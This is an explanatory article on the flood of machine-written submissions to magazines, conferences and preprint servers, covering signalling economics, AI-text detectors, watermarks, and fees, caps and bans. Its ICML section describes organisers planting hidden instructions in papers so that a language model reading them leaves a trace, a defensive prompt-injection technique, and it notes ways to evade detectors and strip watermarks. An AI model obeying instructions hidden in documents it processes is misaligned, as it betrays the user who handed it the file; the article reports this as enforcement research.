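# Machine-written submissions to institutions and the filters against them

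## What a written submission used to tell its reader

A machine-written submission is a text written wholly or mainly by a language model (a program that produces fluent prose on request) and submitted to an institution that accepts writing from the public. It may be a job application, a journal manuscript, a short story, a survey response or a comment on a proposed regulation. Most such channels are open to anyone. This was manageable for a long time because writing takes time, and most people with little to say did not bother. *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, describes these channels as systems that relied on the difficulty of writing to limit volume. Language models have removed most of that difficulty, and the people who receive submissions cannot keep up.

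The effort of writing limited the number of submissions and also gave the reader information about the sender. An employer with no other use for a cover letter could still learn from a careful one that the applicant was capable and wanted the job. Either function can fail on its own, and a measure that restores one may not restore the other.

### The costly signal

The standard account of what a reader can learn from effort comes from economics. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what an employer who cannot observe ability before hiring could learn from what applicants choose to show. Spence distinguished signals, which applicants can change, such as education, from indices, which they cannot, such as age. Acquiring a signal takes money, time or mental strain, and the signal separates applicants only if the able need less of these to acquire it than the weak. If everyone needs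 the same amount, applicants who face the same rewards make the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from it.

Suppose an application letter improves its sender's odds of an interview, and that improvement is worth $40. Writing the letter takes $20 worth of effort for an able applicant and $60 worth for a weak one. The able applicant gains $20 by writing and the weak one loses $20, so only able applicants write. If half of 100 possible applicants are able, the employer receives 50 letters, all from able people. A language model then reduces the effort to $1 worth for both groups. Everyone gains $39 by writing, so all 100 send letters, half of them from weak applicants. The employer has twice as many letters to read, and receiving one no longer indicates that the applicant is able.

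The $40 would not last. Employers rewarded letters because letters predicted ability, and in Spence's model they revise such beliefs as they see how their hires turn out. Judd Kessler, an economist at the Wharton business school, argues in Knowledge at Wharton that the tailored cover letter has become "a prerequisite rather than a differentiator", so applicants gain little by sending one but still hurt their chances if they don't.

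Spence's numerical example shows why it matters whether a language model just makes writing easier or makes it equally easy for everyone. Workers in one group produce 1 and workers in the other produce 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone at or above some level y\* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers stay below y\* if 1 > 2 − y\*, and the more productive workers reach it if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, so any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the groups perfectly. If a tool made education a hundred times cheaper for everyone, the costs would still be two to one, and the employer could restore the separation with a threshold between 100 and 200. But if the tool made the costs equal, no threshold would separate the groups.

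The milder outcome is possible in theory. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how journal editors should read submissions, cites a model by Cetemen and Ozdenoren in which able senders still distinguish themselves when AI generates the content, though doing so is a heavier burden. Which outcome describes real applications is an empirical question, and Galdin and Silbert are among the economists who have studied it, in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025).

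Kessler adds that a cover letter conveyed interest as well as quality. Suppose two equally able people would each need $20 worth of effort to write one. One wants the job badly and values the letter's benefit at $40, while the other is applying everywhere and values it at $10. Only the first writes a letter, but if the effort falls to $1 worth, both do. They differ in how much they want the job, so almost any burden placed on both, if set at the right level, will separate them again. Kessler's example is taking a current employee out for coffee, which takes an hour the applicant could have spent on something else. A lost signal of ability is harder to replace, because it needs a task that able people find easier even when everyone has the same model to help.

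The old arrangement was not necessarily fair. In Spence's example, the less productive group is worse off than if nobody signalled, and the more productive group can be too, because it pays for the schooling. The wealthy could also always hire help with a letter or a paper, as Schneier on Security points out, so a polished text partly reflected wealth.

### Cheap to write, still costly to read

The employer with 100 letters also has less time to read each one, which would be a problem even if every applicant were honest. Ten hours of reading allows six minutes per letter, down from twelve when there were 50.

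Writing time has fallen much further than reading time, and the gap is widest where a text looks plausible and a reader must check whether it is true. *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, a list kept by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, includes a cybersecurity firm that cut the drafting of a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds. An essay published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, discusses curl, an open-source program whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has documented a growing number of bug reports written with language models. A minority point to real vulnerabilities, but to find out which, a maintainer has to do most of the work of validating each report by hand, and that takes as much effort as it always did.

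Several economic models from late 2026 explore the consequences of easier writing. In *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), readers may ignore a paper, spend effort verifying it, or trust it unchecked. As writing takes less effort, more papers compete for the same attention, so the attention spent verifying each one becomes more valuable, even though checking itself hasn't changed. *The Verification Bottleneck* summarises a model by Bergstrom and Gross that adds a loop: extra submissions strain reviewers, strained reviewers make more mistakes, and those mistakes encourage more submissions. The last step is important because a weak paper that isn't worth sending to a careful referee may well be worth sending to a tired one. These models show what could happen, but they don't establish how quickly the loop runs at any real journal.

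Many employers and peer reviewers now use models to assess submissions too, but this helps less than it might seem to. The O'Reilly essay argues that a checker built from the same models as the text may share its blind spots. *AI-Augmented Research* reaches a similar result formally: papers written with the same AI share its errors, and an AI reviewer that screens for agreement removes the evidence that would have corrected them.

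Printing offers a partial precedent for machine-written submissions. Before it, a scribe needed about a year to copy a book, and the O'Reilly essay suggests that readers could tell from this scarcity what was worth their time. Printing removed that signal, and in 1545 the scholar Conrad Gessner complained of a "confusing and harmful abundance of books". The remedy that lasted was the edited journal, which Henry Oldenburg brought to London 120 years later, in 1665, with the *Philosophical Transactions*. Although writing was easy to produce by then, it was hard to get Oldenburg to publish it.

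### Assisted, machine-written and automated

People who argue about "AI submissions" are often talking about different things. AI-assisted text is a person's own work that they used a model to edit, translate or polish. Machine-written text comes wholly or mainly from a model, but a person asks for it, may read it, and sends it. In automated submission, an agent both writes the text and sends it. An agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions such as opening web pages and filling in forms. Sending machine-written text still takes a person a few minutes per item. An agent removes that work, so the number of submissions depends on the sender's computing budget.

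Institutions differ on how much AI help they accept. The journal In the Library with the Lead Pipe's *AI Policy* accepts tools that refine existing writing, such as a word processor's grammar suggestions, but refuses work that used generative tools beyond the brainstorming and outlining stages. The Schneier on Security essay is more permissive. It accepts a job seeker using a model to polish a résumé, or a scientist whose first language is not English using one for help that richer colleagues used to buy. It argues against using a model to lie about identity or experience, or to help a lobbyist pass off many letters as the views of many people.

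Honest use of AI still gives readers more to read. In *The cost of AI Over-Gloss*, published in January 2026, the researcher Todd Gureckis described papers polished past the point of usefulness, with too many figures and a 60-page appendix of supplementary analyses, though they were neither lazy nor wrong. Authors used to have to decide whether an extra table was worth including, because making one took an afternoon.

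The filters also differ in what they select for. A filter for humanity lets through what a person wrote, a filter for effort lets through what took its sender work or money, and a filter for quality lets through what is good. A dull story that somebody wrote hastily by hand passes a filter for humanity but should fail one for quality. A model's report of a real security hole in curl fails a filter for humanity but should pass one for quality, since the maintainers would want to have it. If a company paid a fee on each of a thousand machine-written comments, they would pass a filter for effort but not one for humanity.

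The filter an institution needs depends on why it asks for writing. Curl's maintainers want true reports and have little reason to care who found the bug. A pollster needs answers from a real person, and how well they are written hardly matters. An employer wants to learn about the applicant, so an excellent letter is no help if it would have been just as good from anyone else. Magazines can choose whether to care who wrote a story. Strange Horizons, a science fiction and fantasy magazine, has never asked its authors to prove they are human and says it looks for good writing.

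When readers filter for quality under pressure, they mistake polish for substance. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models a journal that rewards both. The journal's approval encourages more substantive work only while its reward for presentation, relative to substance, stays below a threshold. That threshold falls as presentation takes less effort. On this reasoning, a journal's approval could stop encouraging more substantive work even if its standards stayed the same.

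### Clarkesworld

The best-known early case is *Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine that Neil Clarke has published since 2006. It takes stories from anyone at almost any time. According to Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions*, before the AI-written stories began arriving, the magazine typically received about 1,100 submissions a month and paid 12 cents a word. At that rate, a 5,000-word story earns $600.

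Clarke had seen plagiarised stories increase slowly since the early pandemic, sent by people who wanted to be published without doing the work. Then chatbots arrived, and by the middle of February 2023 Clarke was banning the senders of 38% of that month's submissions (*A Concerning Trend*, 2023). On 20 February, more than 50 machine-written stories came in before noon, and Clarke closed the magazine to new work. By then it had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, Clarke told NPR Illinois (*A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions*, 2023). Other editors were seeing the same thing, and magazines that paid well and never closed to submissions had it worst, as Spence's reasoning would predict. Websites promoting "write for money" schemes pointed people to the highest rates, and once a story takes almost no effort to produce, even a very small chance of $600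 makes it worth sending.

The magazine reopened in March 2023 and has stayed open. By June 2024, about half of the 1,500 to 2,500 stories it received each month were machine-written, according to Post Alley's *The Big Sort* (2024). In *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, Clarke (2026) reported 14,805 submissions for 2025, excluding those that led to bans. That is 1,233 a month, about 130 more than the year before. Stories that Clarke found suspicious but could not be sure about rose by about the same amount, so they account for the whole increase. The number of stories that raised no suspicion must be close to what the magazine received before chatbots. The first waves of machine-written stories were fully generated and came from outside the United States, but newer ones tend to be partly generated, and the United States now sends the most.

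In May 2025, Clarke described the sorting step that keeps the magazine open to submissions. Authors must first declare that they used no AI tools for drafting, translation or any other help. An automated check, which Clarke programmed and keeps secret, then diverts suspicious stories into a separate queue that the magazine's first readers never see. Clarke reads that queue alone. He bans a sender only when he is certain they used AI; if he is 99% sure, he rejects the story and flags the author for a closer look next time. Stories that the check misjudged go back to the main pile after a delay of hours to a couple of weeks, and the magazine has published some of them. Clarke calls the check a pressure valve. It saves no time overall, but it lets the other readers concentrate on stories that might be publishable, and with it the magazine has got through surges much worse than the one that made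 it close submissions.

This is decent evidence that an open channel can survive, but much weaker evidence that the sorting is accurate. Clarke reports no sign that false alarms have affected which stories the magazine accepts. But the same person wrote the check and judges its false alarms, and a machine-written story that fooled both would not be counted. The arrangement also depends on one editor being willing to do a lot of extra reading, and it has already displaced the magazine's plans to invite stories in other languages. Even so, the magazine was still publishing in October 2026, at 241 issues (Liptak, 2026, *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades*).

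### Other channels, and four answers

A magazine that turns away a good story by mistake does limited harm, but mistakes in most of the other channels do more. Employers may have to sort 250 or more candidates for one job, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and universities read application essays for much the same purpose. In science, the pressure falls on journals, conferences, funders and preprint servers, the public archives that post papers before peer review. One preprint server, SocArXiv, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026). Pollsters who recruit online have to worry that a program is filling in the questionnaire, and government agencies that invite comments on draft rules have to worry about who, if anyone, holds the opinions they receive. Narayanan lists 50 kinds of message,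 including insurance claims and dating-app openers.

On the day *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions, Clarke admitted to having no solution. Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023) reported posts in which Clarke called detectors unreliable and said that charging authors to submit would shut out too many honest ones. People are still arguing over those two remedies and two others. Advocates of detection want institutions to use software, trained readers or both to identify and reject machine-written text. Those who favour limits and fees want to restore a deterrent by charging senders, rationing their attempts or penalising abuse. Supporters of vouching and verification would admit only people whom an established member endorses, or who can prove that they are real and distinct individuals. Others would stop judging people by their prose and look at past work, references,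 interviews and supervised tests.

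## The case for detecting machine-written text and turning it away

The fullest public defence of detection comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, which used it in 2026 on its track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. The track's rules allowed AI in the research but required people to write the paper themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The track's chairs then ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector. They rejected 178 of the 969 without review and said they would reject another 123 unless their authors showed that they had followed the rule. The chairs, Alex Lu, Seth Lazar and David Rugamer, and two assistant chairs explained their reasons in a post, *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position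 Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026).

### The chairs' argument

The argument begins with who has to check a paper. A model's prose is often slick but can depart from what the author meant, and an author who submits it unchecked leaves reviewers to find out whether it does. In 2025 about 35% of reviewers for the NeurIPS Position Paper Track were unresponsive, according to *What's new for the Position Paper Track at NeurIPS 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026), and the organisers needed so many emergency reviewers that decisions came out late.

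Reviewers can't tell a paper whose author checked every line a model produced from one whose author pasted in the output without reading it. The NeurIPS chairs accept that someone might do that checking and use the model only to rephrase people's ideas, but reviewers would have to rely on the author's declaration. The chairs decided that declarations weren't enough because too many submissions appeared to break the rule.

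The chairs put the burden of proof on authors. Authors who use AI heavily but responsibly often look the same from outside as those who use it irresponsibly, and telling them apart takes somebody's time. The chairs think it would be wrong to make the research community spend that time, since authors can avoid the problem by using less AI in the final draft or by keeping records of how they used it. They also see no benefit to the community that would make up for the extra work when authors delegate the writing of a final paper to AI.

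The chairs could object that readers had to take too much of a rejected paper on trust even if it was correct and original, so examples of good machine-written work don't refute the argument. But the argument is most persuasive where the prose is most of what the author contributes. The chairs made their claim specifically about argumentative work, and the main NeurIPS programme had a different AI policy.

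Other conferences require disclosure instead. ICLR, another machine learning conference, rejects papers whose authors used language models extensively and didn't disclose it. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned generated text in 2026. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, announced that the conference will now accept such text from authors who disclose it and take full responsibility for the work. Detectors are still useful under these rules, because organisers who want to enforce disclosure have to find the authors who didn't disclose.

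### How a detector scores a paper

Many early detectors measured how predictable a text was. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and if a text's actual words have unusually high probabilities, a model may have written them. Emi and Spero (2024) point out in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that this approach wrongly flags the Declaration of Independence, which is highly predictable because it is in the models' training data.

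Pangram is a neural network that learns to classify text from labelled examples. According to Emi and Spero's 2024 description, the company started with about 28 million documents that people had written by 2021, before ChatGPT. For each human document it used in training, it had a language model write a counterpart on the same subject and of about the same length. For a three-star café review, the model would write another three-star review of that café. This stops the classifier from relying on topic or length, so it has to learn how models write. The company then ran the trained classifier on more of the human documents, added the ones it wrongly flagged to the training set with new counterparts, and trained it again. It repeated this until the classifier stopped improving. On human documents kept out of training, the false positive rate (the share of human-written texts that a detector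 flags) fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. These are the company's own figures for a version now more than two years old.

The version that NeurIPS used splits a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags each window whose estimated probability of containing machine-written text is above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a 6,000-word paper with 18 of its 20 windows flagged scores 90%. Raising the 0.75 threshold would protect more human writers but lower the detector's recall, the share of machine-written text it catches.

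The detector flags a window as a unit, so a paper can score 100% even if a model wrote only part of it. When the chairs had a model finish passages that a person had begun, the detector never flagged one in which the model's share was 20% or less, but it might flag one with a larger share. An author who wrote half of every window could therefore, in principle, score 100%.

### What the detector found

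In the first run, 273 of the position papers, or 28.2%, scored 100%. The NeurIPS chairs found this surprisingly high. Audits had put the detector's false positive rate below 0.1%, and it had rated only 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as machine-written. The chairs compared the result with papers from other tracks and years, including papers from FAccT 2022, which came out before ChatGPT and resemble position papers in style.

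| Papers | Scored 50% or more | Scored 90% or more | Scored 100% | Number checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT, 2022 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 159 |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 204 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 996 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% | 996 |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% | 536 |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% | 971 |

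(The chairs' table has two more position papers than the 969 in their text.)

None of the 159 papers from before ChatGPT scored 50% or higher. That sample can't rule out a false positive rate of up to about 2%, but that would be only about 19 of the 969 papers, so false alarms on purely human writing can't explain 273 top scores. The rise in the datasets track also suggests that AI writing increased well beyond position papers.

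The comparison is less helpful for edited text, because the FAccT 2022 papers were written before ChatGPT was released, whereas the 2026 authors were allowed to use a model for copy-editing. If copy-editing alone produced high scores, the chairs would be rejecting people who had followed the rule.

A 300-word window might be flagged because of a few machine-written sentences, so the chairs also tried windows of about 100 and about 50 words. Shorter windows locate machine text more precisely but give the classifier less text to analyze. To measure how much this weakened detection, the chairs tested ten position papers written entirely by ChatGPT. With the default 300-word windows, all ten scored 100%. With 100-word windows, all ten scored at least 70%, but only seven reached 90%. With 50-word windows, seven reached 50% and none reached 90%. The chairs chose the 100-word windows, which reduced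 the share of real submissions scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%. Some of that drop must be machine-written papers that the classifier missed, since the shorter windows also lowered the scores of the ChatGPT papers.

The other test used ten 100-word passages from FAccT 2022 papers. The NeurIPS chairs had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, rework each passage in ways ranging from proofreading, which the rule allowed, to writing a new passage from a one-sentence plan, which the rule prohibited. The detector flagged the clearly forbidden uses but none of the permitted edits, even those that changed the wording a lot.

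Ten passages is a very small test. If the detector wrongly flagged one polished passage in ten, a sample of ten would still contain no false alarm about a third of the time. An occasional error would do little harm to a whole paper, because a score of 90% requires nearly every window to be flagged. But the errors may not be independent. An author who polishes one page with a model has probably polished the rest too, so a detector that wrongly flags one page may wrongly flag them all. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which detectors frequently classed human-written but AI-polished reviews as machine-written.

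Newer detectors are designed to measure how much AI has edited a text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) divides scores from the detector EditLens into three zones: human below 0.16, AI-edited from 0.16 to 0.63, and AI-generated above that. *MixDetect* (2026) introduces a detector that scores individual words and measures the scope and intensity of the editing separately, then multiplies them to get the overall amount. Suppose a model lightly edits 80% of one paper, at an intensity of 0.25, and completely rewrites 20% of another, at an intensity of 1. Both papers have an overall score of 0.2, but the NeurIPS rule would probably allow the first and might well forbid the second. An editor could use the separate scope and intensity scores to distinguish the two cases.

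### Who lost their papers, and who could appeal

The NeurIPS chairs rejected 77 papers solely because they scored 90% or more. With 100-word windows, 12.7% of submissions scored that high, which is more than 77 papers, so the chairs presumably counted the rest under their other criteria. They rejected another 79 papers that scored at least 80% and had a further reason for suspicion: either the author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them scoring above 80%, or an author had another paper rejected without review. They also rejected 22 that scored at least 50% and came from authors who had declared that they used no AI or had declared nothing. The chairs normally allowed no appeal for these 178 papers, but they did allow appeals for the 123 that scored between 80% and 90% with no further reason for suspicion.

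With 100-word windows, the detector flagged at least half the text in 62.3% of submissions, or roughly 600 papers. The chairs' thresholds led them to act against 301, so about half of the heavily flagged papers went on to review. The chairs clearly preferred missing machine-written papers to rejecting human ones, although they also used an author's other submissions as evidence, which made the decision on a paper depend on more than its own text.

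*When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (2026), an essay on a statistics blog, notes that the call for papers required people to do most of the writing, so the rejections should not have surprised authors. The essay also reports a common objection to detection, that machine text will keep changing to get past it. NeurIPS had the advantage of screening early. Pangram is sold to the public, so next year's authors can run their drafts through it and revise them until the score falls. Some will rewrite the paper themselves, as the chairs want, but others will look for a tool that does it for them.

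### Version histories

To appeal, an author had to show how the paper came to be written. The NeurIPS chairs asked for a link to an online copy with its version history, on which the author had to mark three points:

- a version from before any AI editing, which already contained the substance of the paper
- the version immediately after the most substantial AI edits
- the paper as submitted

The author then had to show that the AI edits had added no substance and that people had checked the text afterwards. The chairs said they might consider well-justified equivalents. Authors who didn't want to appeal could withdraw.

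A good version history shows whether the writer had the ideas before using a model, which is what the rule was about, whereas a detector's score is a guess about who chose the words. The history can also clear someone whose polished prose a detector has wrongly flagged. The chairs expect such records to become standard.

In Spence's model, a version history can signal honest authorship if honest authors can produce one more easily than dishonest ones. For now they probably can, since someone who drafts a paper in an online editor over several weeks gets a history automatically, while faking one takes work. But a history shows only when words appeared in a file, not whether someone retyped them from a chatbot's window. An agent that can write a paper could probably also write it in stages, with corrections, if told to.

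The demand also came late. The policy that authors had agreed to required a declaration but did not mention version histories. An honest author whose program saved over old drafts could have had little to show by the deadline of 15 June 2026. Appeals also return some of the work of checking to the conference, because someone has to read each dossier. The chairs do not appear to have published the outcomes of the appeals, which would indicate how many honest authors had scored between 80% and 90%.

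### Catching reviewers at ICML

ICML, another large machine learning conference, enforced a no-AI rule on reviewers without judging their prose. It had 24,661 submissions in 2026, up from 6,538 in 2023, and it requires many authors to review papers in return. Reviewers worked under one of two policies. One banned language models entirely, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews but not for judging the work. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, stress that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy was assigned to the ban, and that everyone under the ban had either chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

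The organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out. A person reading the file wouldn't notice them, but a language model given the file would usually follow them and leave a recognisable trace in its review. A person then checked every review that contained the trace. The organisers calculated that the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban was 1 in 10,000.

Agarwal and colleagues found 795 reviews, by 506 reviewers, that broke the ban, and ICML deleted them. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and ICML rejected all 497 of those papers, about 2% of all submissions. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the trace. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a reviewer's breach of the AI policy can lead to the rejection of every paper with their name on it, whatever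 its merit, so the penalty can also fall on co-authors who did nothing wrong. Agarwal and colleagues said they were not judging the quality of the reviews, only that the reviewers had broken a promise.

This strongly supports the NeurIPS chairs' view of declarations without depending on a detector. The true number of broken promises was also much higher than the number caught. After the conference, Kim and colleagues anonymously surveyed reviewers, excluding those who had been caught. Of the 732 who had worked under the ban, 165, or 22.5%, said they had used a language model anyway. The hidden instructions had flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. One figure counts reviewers and the other counts reviews, but that can't explain so large a gap. The organisers had expected to miss many cases because the method was easy to get around, was public for almost all of the review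 period, and mainly caught people who gave a model the whole file and pasted in its answer.

Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on a sample of reviews. It rated 52.2% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, compared with 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy. Pangram may have wrongly flagged some of the rest, but the results suggest that the ban reduced AI use without coming close to ending it.

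The ban made almost no difference to the acceptance rate. The organisers had randomly switched 1,686 papers from the permissive policy to the ban, and 27.0% of these were accepted, compared with 26.5% of those that stayed under the permissive policy. Because so many reviewers ignored their policy, this comparison measures the effect of the rule, not of AI itself. Still, it gives a conference little reason to spend much on enforcing such a ban. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *How reviewers used LLMs at ICML 2026* that ICML 2027 will apply the permissive policy to every paper. They found rules about particular uses of AI difficult to enforce and suggest clearer guidance, with examples of acceptable use.

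Hidden instructions give an institution much better grounds for accusing someone than a detector does, because the trace they leave is evidence that the person gave a particular document to a model. They work only when the institution supplies that document, so a journal can use them to check reviews but not manuscripts, which are finished before they arrive.

### Watermarks

AI companies could put a trace in everything their models write. ICML's organisers called their hidden instructions a watermark, but the term more often refers to a statistical pattern that a model's maker builds into its output. Emi and Spero describe a 2023 proposal by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in which the model uses certain "green" tokens (words or parts of words) more often than it otherwise would. Anyone who knows which tokens are green can count them and compare the total with the number expected by chance.

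Suppose half of all tokens are green. A 200-token passage by a person should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above the average and would happen by chance less than one time in ten million, provided the tokens are roughly independent. Longer texts make the test more sensitive. A watermark's false positive rate can be calculated in advance, whereas an ordinary classifier's has to be estimated from samples of human writing and may be higher for kinds of writing that the samples left out. A person with an unusual or very plain style has no particular reason to favour green tokens.

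Text carries a watermark only if the model's maker adds one. Emi and Spero called detection by watermark impractical in 2024 because several models without one were already open source. Anyone who has downloaded such a model can keep using it, whatever its maker later decides. If every large AI company added watermarks, they would still catch casual users of those companies' chatbots, but people determined to avoid detection could use a model without one. They could also have another model paraphrase a watermarked text, which Emi and Spero note can easily remove the watermark.

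Even if every company took part, NeurIPS couldn't learn what it wanted to know from a watermark. If a scientist asks a watermarked model to correct a paragraph, the model writes the paragraph out again, and the new copy may contain the watermark even though all the ideas and most of the words are the scientist's.

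## The case for limits, fees and penalties

An institution that caps submissions or charges for them doesn't have to work out who wrote each one. The NeurIPS chairs needed a detector, thresholds and an appeals process because their rule was about authorship. arXiv, the largest preprint server, lets authors use AI if they disclose it. Since October 2026 it has limited every submitter to two papers a month, however they wrote them. Supporters of these measures argue that submissions multiplied because they became so easy to send, and that institutions can reduce the number by making it harder again.

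### The sender's sum

A submission is worth sending when the chance of success multiplied by the prize exceeds the cost. Someone with a 1% chance of winning $2,000 can expect an average of $20 from each attempt. If writing takes $50 worth of effort, they won't bother. If a language model cuts the effort to $1 worth, they gain an average of $19 per attempt and have reason to send as many as they can. A $25 fee raises the cost to $26, which is more than the $20 they can expect to win, so they stop.

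The fee doesn't fully restore the old conditions. When writing took $50 worth of effort, only people with a chance above 2.5% had reason to write. At a total of $26, the threshold is 1.3%, so people with a 2% chance, who used not to write, now do. A $49 fee would bring back the old threshold, but few institutions know their senders' odds well enough to calculate it, so most would have to find it by trial and error.

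A $25 fee deters senders who expect to win less than $25, whether or not they use a machine. A machine-written grant bid with a 5% chance of winning $2,000 is worth $100 to its sender, who will pay the fee. A person with a 1% chance won't, because their bid is worth only $20. A company could send a thousand such machine-written bids and expect to make $74 on each after the fee and other costs. That may be acceptable if the odds reflect quality, because the fee then discourages people who know their work is weak. But if overworked readers mistake polish for substance, polished but empty bids have better odds, and their senders will pay too.

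A fee also favors the wealthy. Suppose two authors want publication equally and each has a 5% chance of it, but the richer one would pay up to $2,000 for it and the poorer one only $300. An attempt is worth $100 to the richer author and $15 to the poorer one, so a $25 fee stops only the poorer one. This was Clarke's reason for not charging authors at *Clarkesworld*.

A fee doesn't limit how many submissions a person sends if each is worth more to them than the fee. A cap leaves the first submission free but rules out the twentieth, so a person with twenty papers has to pick the best. A penalty applies only if the institution catches the sender. A 2% chance of losing access worth $1,000 adds $20 to the expected cost of submitting.

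Unlike a flat fee, penalties can therefore create the difference in cost between groups that Spence's model requires, because honest senders are unlikely to be penalized and so expect to lose almost nothing. A refundable deposit could work similarly. If readers returned a $25 deposit to 95% of serious senders and 10% of the others, it would cost serious senders $1.25 on average and the others $22.50. But somebody would have to judge every submission to decide on the refund, and an institution short of readers may have nobody to spare.

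### Prior review and the one-year ban at arXiv

Volunteer moderators at arXiv check that a submission is a serious piece of research, but they don't referee it. Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded the server in 1991, told Singh (2025) that an experienced moderator could often judge a paper at a glance. A glance isn't enough for machine-written papers, because the abstract and any single paragraph may look reasonable, and only someone who tries to follow the argument will notice the missing steps. Ginsparg watched his son ask a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it produced a professional-looking paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv.

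The reward for getting a paper onto arXiv is modest, but the server rejected few papers before 2023. Some authors want to pad a CV or collect citations. In computer science, a paper on arXiv can itself bring status, as the research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson points out in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

On 31 October 2025, arXiv tightened its rules for computer science position papers and surveys of existing research. Authors now have to prove that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted the work. The Decoder reported that many of the papers behind the change were AI-generated. The rule makes authors wait months and face a real risk of rejection, which is a lot for someone who wants an easy line on a CV. arXiv's moderators also no longer have to judge these papers on their merits. But referees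 elsewhere do, and some of the position papers probably went to venues like the NeurIPS track, which was already short of reviewers. Honest survey writers lose the main benefit of a preprint server, which is that readers can see the work before review.

In January 2026 arXiv began requiring newcomers to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model had written. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, gave examples, including references to papers that don't exist and a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. He reasoned that if the authors missed these, readers can't trust anything else in the paper.

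Dietterich said that after the year-long ban, authors would need a peer-reviewed venue to accept their work before they could post it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this condition applies in some cases, depending on the offence, and typically ends after three accepted papers. All co-authors who agreed to be named share the responsibility. If a physics collaboration with thousands of members posts an offending paper, arXiv will leave the collaboration to find and punish whoever was responsible.

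A one-year ban from arXiv deters people roughly in proportion to how much they have to lose. It is a serious loss for a physicist who posts every few months but means little to someone who wanted to post one paper and never return. Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that produce papers and sell places on the author list. But the ban falls on the customers named as authors, so a mill loses business only if future customers hear about the bans and are put off.

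Richardson doubts that arXiv can enforce the rule. Zhao and colleagues found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025, and they estimate that thousands of manuscripts containing them will appear on arXiv each year. Staff would have to decide each case and answer the appeals. If they pursue only a few cases to save time, the risk may be too small to deter senders. For a sender who values access at $1,000, reducing the chance of losing it from 2% to 0.5% cuts the expected penalty per paper from $20 to $5.

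A more basic objection is that bans catch only careless senders. Anyone can delete a chatbot's leftover remark and use a simple program to check that each reference exists. The hollow papers that worry Ginsparg could contain neither error. Sigurðsson acknowledges that arXiv's checking tools are useful only for a short time, because AI keeps changing and users react to the server's measures.

The ban's high standard of evidence makes it unlikely that arXiv will punish an innocent author, which is more than a detector can offer. An author who reads a draft closely enough to remove invented references has also done some of the checking that arXiv wants, but an author could have a second model do the reading instead. The ban seems justified as a punishment for negligence, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce submissions much. arXiv received just over 30,000 submissions in March 2026,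 before the ban, and 40,363 in September.

### Two papers a month

arXiv's submission cap took effect on 1 October 2026. It limits each person to two submissions per calendar month and three papers under consideration at once. Moderators had previously limited unusually prolific submitters at their own discretion. Writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explained that there used to be a fairly obvious practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and that AI has made it hard to say where that limit lies. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

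September's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. The cap counts all submitted papers, including those arXiv rejects, because moderators spend time on both. An author who submits a weak paper therefore has one fewer place for a strong paper that month. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), Dietterich said that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result. A cap is a reasonable response. Few people finish more than 24 papers a year, so it doesn't restrict most authors, and moderators can apply it without judging anyone's prose.

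The totals kept rising, however, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported in November.

| Month | Submissions to arXiv | New measures since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 20,569 | |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 | |
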